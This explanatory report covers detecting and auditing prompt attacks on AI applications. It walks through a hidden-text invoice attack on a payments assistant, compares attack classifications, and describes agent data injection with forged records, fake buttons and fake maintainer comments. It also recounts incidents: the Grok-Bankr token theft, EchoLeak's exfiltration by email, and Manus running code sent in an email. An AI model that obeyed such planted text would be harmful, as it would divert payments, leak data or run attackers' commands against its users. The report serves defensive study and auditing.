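# Detecting and auditing prompt attacks on AI-enabled applications

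## What is a prompt attack, and how does text become an action?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It can continue a question with an answer, and developers can train it to write requests that other software carries out. An AI-enabled application is software that uses an LLM to interpret input, make decisions or choose actions. Examples include a program that summarises an inbox and an assistant that enters invoices in an accounting system. If the model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, the application is an agent.

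A prompt is the text that a model receives. A prompt attack is any input written to make an AI-enabled application behave against its owner's or user's wishes. Attackers can use ordinary language, so if an application reads email, they can try to attack it by sending an email. How much harm an attack can do depends on what the application does with the model's output.

### One request in eight stages

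*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a typical application into eight stages. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the client gathers the model's input, runs the functions the model requests and exchanges messages with the user. Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department asks an AI payments assistant to enter a supplier's new invoice and prepare the payment.

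1. The clerk types the request.
2. The client looks up which tools the assistant has. A tool is a function that the application can run, for example to open a document, change a supplier's record or schedule a payment. Zhang and colleagues assume that the client finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside data and functions, but their analysis does not depend on it.
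3. The client joins the clerk's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the list of tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. In a side step, labelled 3*, the application may fetch stored documents and add them to the prompt, which is retrieval, or add notes from earlier sessions, which is memory.
4. The model returns text. Some of it may be a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the client run a particular function, such as opening the invoice.
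5. The client runs the function and collects the result.
6. The client assembles a final prompt that includes the results.
7. The model writes its final response.
8. The client delivers the response to the clerk.

Stages 3 to 5 can repeat many times. The assistant might open the invoice, look up the supplier and then schedule the payment. Each result goes back into the prompt before the model writes the next tool call. Some applications use only a few of the stages.

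Text becomes an action between Stages 4 and 5. The model has no direct access to the accounting system, so it writes a line that names a function and the values to use, and the client runs that function with whatever credentials the company has given the assistant. The client can check that the line is well formed and that the assistant is allowed to use the function, but neither check shows whether the model wrote the line because of the clerk's request or because of a sentence in the invoice.

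### Where the attacker's text comes in

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user and types the attack at Stage 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a financial agent to drop its safety guidelines, enter a "debug mode" and print the last ten credit card numbers it processed.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the application will read, and the user may have no part in the attack. The text can arrive by retrieval at Stage 3*, for example when a product-review page contains a hidden claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator. It can also arrive in a tool's result at Stage 5, for example when an inbox search returns an email with an instruction for the agent to delete a project folder. An attacker can also mislead an agent with false data that contains no instruction, such as a forged sender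 name (agent data injection).

The direct form came to light first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the weakness in GPT-3 to its developer, OpenAI, on 3 May 2022 and made the report public that September. The name "prompt injection" appeared on 13 May in a post by a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, whom Willison, a software developer and blogger, later credited with coining it. It became widely known through Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions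 meant to trick it.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) then described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker with no access to the application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, whereas researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Instructions hidden from human visitors to a web page took effect when the user had Microsoft's Bing Chat open beside the page. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program code.

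A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. Prompt injection, by Willison's definition as recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt. One message can do both. But an attack on a payments assistant often needs no jailbreak, because changing a supplier's bank details is a routine task that safety training gives the model no reason to refuse.

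### The missing boundary between instructions and data

All of these injections work because the model receives everything as a single text. *Agentic AI and Security*, a practitioner's guide from 2025, describes an agent as a growing document. The user adds some text, the model adds what fits next, the client adds the result of a tool call, and the model continues from there. The guide gives the example of a client that wraps a tool's result in a note saying the text is for information only. The note is more text in the same document, and nothing guarantees that it will work. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, locates the weakness in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, where trusted instructions and untrusted content sit side by side.

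Developers put role tags around each passage to label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give each label a different level of authority. A model should treat text inside a tool tag as information and never follow instructions in it. But the model learns this rule from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how strongly role tags determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged an entire conversation about gardening as user text, including the model's own reasoning.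 The probe still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so the style of the writing had more influence than the tag.

Confusion about roles is also correlated with the success of attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. A second experiment comes closer to showing that the confusion is a cause. Attacks that imitated a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but the success rate fell to 10% when the same arguments were rephrased to remove that style.

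Training does give some protection. In a test where a web page contained a plain fake command to upload a secret file, most of the models complied in 0 to 2% of attempts. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the rate to 56 to 70%. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. They tested only OpenAI models, the newest from the GPT-5 family, so the exact rates will not apply to other systems. But their explanation fits how LLMs in general receive input, and if it is right, defences will do worst against attacks that look new.

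### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever the user typed, such as a username, an attacker can type a "username" that ends the intended command and starts another one that deletes the table of users. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database engine never interprets the username as a command.

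Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because of this parallel. In 2022 he hoped for a similar fix, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models at the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, takes the point further. David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people with experience in web security to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce the separation between them. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Marking the data, or training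 a model to prioritise instructions, therefore makes an attack harder without ruling it out. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind SQL injection has. That is a judgement about current models, and a different architecture could change it.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes another comparison, with a weakness that security engineers call the confused deputy. The deputy is a program that holds privileges and acts on behalf of others. It is confused when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its privileges for them.

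The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

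Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. No single line of its code was wrong. The remedy is a capability, an object that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. The user had no capability for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written the debugging output there.

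A programmer can make that repair because statistics and debugging output come from separate parts of the code. A model's tool call is generated from the whole prompt at once, and no line of code records which passage led to it. David C therefore describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", whose confusion developers can limit but cannot remove. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls the tools, and to constrain those tools with ordinary code. David C cites a simple rule from an online discussion that an LLM processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a payments assistant that has just read a supplier's invoice would have no more power over the company's records than the supplier has.

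### The invoice case

Many companies would find that rule inconvenient because updating records from invoices is much of what they want the assistant to do. Suppose the company allows these updates, and an attacker sends an invoice in the supplier's name. The PDF looks normal on screen, but it also contains white text on the white background stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant must replace the account number on file before preparing the payment.

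The clerk makes the same request as before, and Stages 1 and 2 are unchanged. When the client opens the PDF, it extracts all the text regardless of colour, so this time the hidden sentences join the prompt along with the amount and the due date. The model writes a tool call to change the supplier's bank details, followed by the expected one to schedule the payment. The client runs both under the assistant's own account. The accounting system checks that the credentials are valid and that the assistant has permission to edit supplier records, and both checks pass. The clerk reads that the invoice is entered and the payment is ready, but the next payment run sends the money to the attacker.

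Stronger authentication would not have helped, because nobody impersonated the assistant. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) finds the same gap in Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The protocol uses cryptographic authorisations to protect the execution of a transaction, but it doesn't protect the reasoning that generates those authorisations, so a valid transaction can still go against the user's intent.

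The attack can also be simple. Human testers for *Render Before Reading* (2026) repeatedly used a plausible invoice with the attacker's goal added at the bottom, without role-play or a jailbreak. In one test case it succeeded, as plain text, against all four models the testers targeted. It also worked against Claude Opus 4.7, where more elaborate prompts that claimed special authority often failed. These few cases show that a short, dull attack can be enough, but they cannot give a success rate for real invoices. Criminals have tried something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an AI summariser to add a fake priority action to change a vendor's payment details. The assistant only wrote a summary, so an employee would still have had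 to act on it.

### Why some risk remains

Removing the hidden text would stop the attack in this invoice, but it would not resolve the harder case in which the invoice openly states that the supplier has a new bank account, since that is sometimes true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use such cases to argue that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not be enough. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval happened, and a defence that ignores everything in outside content would also ignore genuine approvals.

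They build an informal impossibility argument on this. For any action that an agent may sometimes take, an attacker can supply a false claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A defender who rejects all such claims also rejects the true ones. When they attacked an email assistant by adjusting the apparent context in this way, they succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks. But the argument assumes that the agent has no independent evidence when it decides. For a change of bank details, an employee can get that evidence by ringing the supplier on a number already on file. A company can do this for bank details, but hardly for every step an agent takes.

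Prevention means keeping an attack from reaching the model or leading to a harmful action. Detection means looking for signs of an attack in the text or the application's behaviour, in time for someone to respond. Audit means examining records and testing safeguards to establish what happened and whether the defences work. Detection and audit matter largely because prevention is incomplete. David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to log enough to identify suspicious activity. Zhang and colleagues likewise want operators to expect such failures during normal operation. In the invoice case, the clerk has seen a success message and the accounting system has recorded an authorised change. Without detection or audit, the company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

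## What kinds of attack are there, and how do the classifications compare?

A company that wants to detect attacks like the one on the payments assistant, or audit its defences against them, first has to decide which attacks to include. Several organisations have published classifications, but they use different criteria. An analyst could classify the invoice attack by its entry point (a supplier's document), its technique (an instruction in white text), the attacker's goal (a diverted payment) or the stage of the system's life cycle when it occurs (everyday use rather than training). Most classifications mix these criteria, so one attack often belongs in several categories.

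### OWASP's lists of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks software risks to help developers and security teams decide what to fix first. It published its current list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption (use that runs up costs or blocks the service) come next. The last four are misinformation, hidden context exposure, flaws in the indexes used for retrieval, and improper handling of the model's output.

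These ten items mix attacks, such as prompt injection, with results, such as disclosure, and design weaknesses, such as excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* traces excessive agency to giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. The invoice attack needs both an injection and excessive agency, since it works only if the assistant can change bank details without a second approval.

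For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' votes with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation, which may be right, is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. The count would also be low if injection were rarer than practitioners think, or if victims recorded a data leak without tracing it to a prompt. First place is therefore a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree more clearly on it than on any other risk.

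OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. Many incidents could fall under either list, and OWASP advises reading both.

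The first agentic risk in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* is Agent Goal Hijack, in which malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decisions. The second is Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in which ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs lead to harmful use of legitimate tools. Later entries in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* include risks that hardly arise with a simple chatbot, such as poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents.

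### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It serves security analysts who study how attackers work. MITRE based ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. Each entry in ATLAS describes a technique, which belongs to one or more tactics. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one step of an attack, such as running commands or gaining more privileges. An analyst can describe one attack as a chain of techniques.

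MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry has direct, indirect and triggered variants. The first two match the distinction in the previous section. MITRE's *Triggered* entry describes prompts that take effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment. The invoice attack is indirect, and it is also triggered because nothing happens until the clerk asks the assistant to enter the invoice. ATLAS lists jailbreaks separately.

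MITRE also has entries for the steps before and after the injection. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes how an attacker places text where an AI will later read it, and mentions invoices as an example. *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the use of an agent's tools, which in the invoice case means changing the bank details. The lost money falls under *Financial Harm*. Separate entries are useful to an investigator, who may find evidence of only one step.

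ATLAS also rates the maturity of each technique, so that defenders can tell emerging threats from established ones. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as "realized" and tool invocation as "demonstrated". Both the ratings and the entries can change. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases are now monthly. An auditor who cites an ATLAS technique should therefore record the version. ATT&CK is also beginning to overlap with ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the October additions to ATT&CK.

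### NIST: the attacker's aims, access and knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader scheme that covers attacks on all kinds of machine learning, including systems that only classify or predict. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for researchers, security specialists and standards writers. NIST published this edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 as voluntary guidance and has since posted corrections.

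The NIST scheme sorts attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by three facts about the attacker. The OECD summarises these as the attacker's aim (to damage the system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy), what the attacker can do and access, and how much the attacker knows about how the model learns. For generative AI, the classes include supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on agents. NIST pairs each class with mitigations and discusses their limits.

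The attacker's access and knowledge strongly affect the result of a test. A stranger who can only email a PDF is a weaker opponent than a former employee who knows the assistant's system prompt and the exact names of its tools, so a company learns little about the risk from the former employee by testing against the stranger. The 2025 edition also has an index for referring to individual attacks and mitigations, which Vassilev presented as useful to companies that build compliance-checking products.

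### Fourteen threats to a running application

Zhang and colleagues, whose eight stages the previous section used, wrote for people who operate applications. Zhang and colleagues take their fourteen categories from a forthcoming Singaporean technical reference:

- prompt injection, adversarial inputs, response manipulation, and denial of service or unbounded loops
- live data poisoning and live model poisoning, which corrupt the data or the model of an application already in use
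- sensitive data leakage, cross-context disclosure (one user's data reaching another) and memorisation leakage (training data coming out of the model)
- theft of the deployed model, and removal of watermarks or fingerprints
- model drift, misinformation and misuse of the application.

Some of these need no attacker. For example, a model can drift because its users start asking different questions. Zhang and colleagues include such cases because an operator has to notice a failure whatever its cause. They exclude attacks during training and ordinary software flaws, so their scheme alone would not cover a stolen password for the accounting system. Its main practical advantage is that it connects attack methods to stages of the workflow. For example, hidden text that the assistant reads through a document tool enters at Stage 5, so an operator should look for it there.

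### A scheme for individual attacks on web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies single pieces of attacking text for people who build and test detectors. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of a page that contains an injection and a clean copy of it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

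Each injection has labels on four axes: how it persuades the agent (24 attack types), what the attacker wants (six goals), where it sits on the page (18 placements) and how the attacker worded it. Based on the real pages, Chen and colleagues added fake policy updates, fake verification requests and overrides of the user's preferences to an earlier list of attack types. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shared no language with the page around it. A detector that works only on English text inside English pages could miss many of these cases.

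The labels are finer than OWASP's or NIST's, but the collection is biased. Most candidate pages came from an existing detector's alerts, with a smaller sample found by matching simple text patterns. Three models then classified each page twice, and a page stayed in only if at least four of the six results identified an instruction that tried to redirect an agent. The scheme therefore describes attacks that current models can recognise when prompted to look for them. This filter would have excluded most pages that deceive an agent with false data and no instruction.

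### Disguise, images, slow steering and runaway cost

Attackers can use more than plainly worded orders. The following kinds of attack can occur together, because some are methods of delivery and others are attackers' goals.

Obfuscated text hides an attack from people, filters or both. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* covers text in the background colour, as in the invoice case, as well as hidden page elements and encoded messages. Zhang and colleagues add invisible characters inside words, so a person sees a normal word but a filter searching for it does not find it. An attacker can also disguise the meaning instead of the spelling, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

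Images can carry instructions in text too faint for a person to notice, which text-extraction software then passes to the model. Attackers can also put instructions in a file's metadata, such as a photo's description. A company that scans the text of emails but not the text inside attached images would miss both.

An attacker whose goal is to extract the system prompt can use injection or find a configuration file that contains it. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* treats the prompt as valuable intellectual property. For a payments assistant, the greater danger may be that an attacker can learn from the prompt which rules and tools to design the next attack around. The closest OWASP category is hidden context exposure.

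Gradual steering spreads an attack over many turns. Zhang and colleagues call it response manipulation, a term they also use for tampering with the surroundings or feedback a system relies on. Each message may be harmless on its own, so a test that sends one message and scores one reply cannot measure this risk.

An attacker can also use inputs to make an application waste money or stop serving its users, without stealing anything or getting the model to say anything forbidden. The attacker can send a flood of simple requests or a few that each take a lot of computation. If the application is an agent, text in a document it reads may be enough. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes directives that push an agent into unnecessary searches and tool calls, which use up the budget for outside services. OWASP classifies this as unbounded consumption, while Zhang and colleagues classify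 it as denial of service or unbounded loops.

### Agent data injection

All of the delivery methods so far can carry an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a different kind of attack, agent data injection, in which the model treats the attacker's data as trusted data. The paper classes it as a form of indirect prompt injection, alongside the familiar form in which the model treats data as an instruction.

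Tools usually return structured records. An email tool might return a sender field, which the email service fills in, and a body field, which whoever wrote the email controls. Punctuation marks where each field ends. In an agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that contains a fake second record with a false sender. A conventional program parses the result by exact rules as one email, but a model infers the structure from what is likely and may interpret it as two, the second from a trusted colleague.

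Choi and colleagues express the difference in a short formula. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text that the attacker adds to U. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if A were part of I:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

In an agent data injection, it behaves almost as if A were part of T:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

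In both cases the attacker can write only in the untrusted part, so the left-hand sides are the same. In the second case the instructions stay intact, and the agent continues the user's task using false facts.

SQL injection also imitates punctuation, but it has to do so exactly. Models, by contrast, often accepted the wrong punctuation marks. They also accepted marks that the tool had explicitly labelled as ordinary text, although such labelling is a common defence against older injection attacks.

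#### Attacks on shipping products

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products that people already use.

The first attack made web agents click the wrong button. These agents number each item on a page, and the model chooses what to click by giving its number. A fake product review contained an imitation "Read More" button labelled with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent selected the fake button to read more and bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily guess.

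The second attack ran an attacker's command on a developer's computer. The developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. The attacker had posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment from the maintainer, and the agent ran the command in that fake comment. In the third attack, the description of a proposed code change included a forged record of the agent fetching and reading harmless code. The agent treated the record as its own earlier check of the code and merged the actual change, which was malicious. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

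Asking the user for approval gave little protection. The coding agents asked before acting, but they justified the action with the forged facts. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which item it would click. Choi and colleagues sent reports to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before submitting the paper, and all three companies acknowledged them.

#### Measured success, and why defences miss it

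In tests without an agent, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about records that contained forgeries. The forgeries succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3% of cases with JSON data and 33.3 to 100% with simulated web pages. Complete imitations worked better than partial ones, which succeeded in 11.8 to 20.0% of the JSON cases.

Choi and colleagues then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The gap probably overstates the difference between the two forms, because the instruction injections came from an existing benchmark and the data injections were new. Model developers had therefore had time to train against that kind of instruction injection. Still, the result shows that resistance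 to familiar instruction injections does not carry over to forged data. All the models dated from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

Defences that look for instructions miss data injections because these need not contain any. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector that reads incoming text, caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request also helped little, because the actions fitted the request. AlignmentCheck, which does this, let 94 of the 108 data injections through. It sent the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one.

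Some defences did better. Random field names cut the attack success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary work. In its strictest setting, CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without the defence, a drop few companies would accept for a payments assistant.

A false statement in an invoice is an agent data injection if it imitates a separate record. For example, the invoice might include a fake note from the accounting system saying that an employee has confirmed the supplier's new bank account by phone. The note forges evidence of a check that should protect the company. If the invoice just states openly that the supplier has changed banks, the attack is not an agent data injection, because the model can correctly recognise the statement as the invoice's own claim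 and still be wrong to believe it.

MITRE ATLAS has two related entries. *False RAG Entry Injection* covers a fake document placed inside a real one in a retrieval system, possibly with a false author and date. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers false information as well as instructions, but its definition does not require the model to treat the false information as a trusted record.

### The invoice case under each classification

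The table applies the published definitions to the original invoice attack, which hides an order to change the account number. The last column lists what an auditor would have to add.

| Classification | Where the attack belongs | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection; excessive agency | The document, the hiding method and the record at risk |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Which changes the assistant may make without approval |
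| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt infiltration, obfuscation, indirect and triggered injection, tool invocation, financial harm | The correct result for a genuine invoice |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection that violates integrity during use | The payment process and the company's approval rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt injection through a tool's output; adversarial input; over-privileged tools under misuse | The attacker's access and knowledge, and the loss |
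| BrowseSafe++ | False notice of new bank details (type); unauthorised change (goal); hidden text (placement); business wording (style) | PDF files, which fall outside a scheme for web pages, and payment permissions |

The BrowseSafe++ row describes the attack using the scheme's axes rather than its official labels. OWASP maps its LLM risks to NIST, ATLAS and its own agentic list, so a company can use more than one scheme. But these mappings only connect category names, so two auditors could both report a test of "indirect prompt injection" when one pasted a crude instruction into an email and the other forged an approval record.

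### From a category to a test

To make a category testable, an auditor has to record enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack and agree on whether it worked. The classifications supply different parts of this. NIST contributes the attacker's access and knowledge, Zhang and colleagues the stage of entry, and ATLAS the steps. Chen and colleagues contribute the parts that are easiest to forget: the user's legitimate task, its expected result and a clean copy for comparison. For the invoice case, the fields could look like this:

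| Field | Value for the invoice test |
|---|---|
| Entry point | PDF invoice, read through a document tool at Stage 5 |
| Who can write there | Anyone who can email the accounts department |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the supplier's name but not the system prompt |
| Form of deception | Instruction; then a forged approval record; then an open false claim |
| Disguise, format and language | White text in English; then text inside an image |
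| User's task and trigger | The clerk asks for the invoice to be entered and the payment prepared |
| Tools and permissions | Can edit supplier records and schedule payments |
| Forbidden result | The account number changes without independent confirmation |
| Correct result | Right amount and due date, with the old account number |
| Control case | The same invoice without the attacker's text |
| Versions | Application, model, settings and classification |

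The three forms of deception need separate tests, because a defence that stops one may have no effect on another. The control case is there to catch an assistant that passes all the attack tests by rejecting every invoice, which would make it useless to the accounts department.

The auditor should also define the forbidden result before running the test. Chen and colleagues do this in tests where an attacking program revises its text over repeated attempts. A separate check, written in advance, examines the agent's answer, the changes it made in the test environment, or both. In the invoice case, the check has to read the supplier's record, because the clerk would see the same success message whether or not the account number had changed.

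## What harm have prompt attacks done?

Public evidence of harm comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers attack a real product or a test system and show that the attack works. Attack text found outside research shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that any application followed its instructions. A loss is confirmed when there is an identified victim, something was lost, and there is good reason to think that a prompt attack caused it.

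There are many demonstrations of prompt attacks, and tens of thousands of attacks have been found in the wild, counting those in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Confirmed losses are rare, however. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace's article *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* put the number of confirmed victims at no more than a handful.

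### Confirmed losses

The best-documented theft came to light in early May 2026 and involved two AI systems: Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions. Users can instruct Bankr by posting to its account, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, an X user asked Grok to translate a message and forward the result to Bankrbot. The translation was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, to an address the attacker had chosen. Bankrbot carried it out, and the attacker sold the tokens, worth about $200,000.

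This is another confused deputy attack. Bankrbot treated words from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner, although a stranger had dictated them. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that 80% of the money came back, which leaves about $40,000 missing. Bankr then blocked commands that arrive in Grok's replies. An older version of its agent had the same block, but Bankr had not carried it over to the latest version, so an audit of the older version would not have shown that the safeguard was missing.

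On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets, and it promised to reimburse the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. The cause is less certain this time. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, attributes the theft to prompt injection through the link between Grok and Bankrbot. But Xian's post on X relied on an explanation from the Bankrbot account itself. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of a stranger logging in, which could mean that the attacker had stolen the wallet's private keys. Bankr also told users to check their devices for malware, which suggests that it wasn't sure of the cause.

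*Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) reports that hackers used a flaw in Meta's AI to get past two-factor authentication and take over valuable Instagram accounts. This is a large claim, and a single security blog is weak evidence for it.

The clearest cases involve cryptocurrency, probably because anyone can see a transfer on a public ledger, so the victim cannot easily keep it quiet. A company that pays a fraudster because its AI assistant edited a supplier's record has no reason to publicize it, and may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. The handful of known victims is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there are.

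### What researchers have demonstrated

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read its user's email and files. The security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from start to finish in *EchoLeak*.

An attacker with no access to the company sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential details from the documents. When the employee's program tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. The employee hasn't clicked anything and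 sees at most a broken image. The email also contains an instruction not to mention it, so the answer doesn't show where the attack came from.

The attack got past a classifier for injected prompts, a filter for outside links and a browser rule against loading content from unknown sites. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The company's changes include stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers a way to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, though Copilot may then miss something relevant.

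Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Only researchers are known to have carried it out, so this report counts it as a demonstration. Willison (2025) found it less new than the publicity suggested, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison considers any system exposed if it has access to private data, contact with an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

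#### Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to services such as Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests published by the security company Salt Labs in October 2026. Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus flagged it as malicious and warned the user, but Salt Labs concluded that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction and had stopped only because a safety mechanism classified the action as dangerous.

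The researchers then sent an email containing a small, disguised piece of program code. While trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code on the server where it works and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and the attack no longer works.

The code was harmless, so the test proves only that a stranger's email could run a program inside the agent's environment, not how much a criminal could have taken from there. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* had shown a different route, in which injected text got Manus to open part of its machine to the public internet without asking anyone. Closing one route had left another open.

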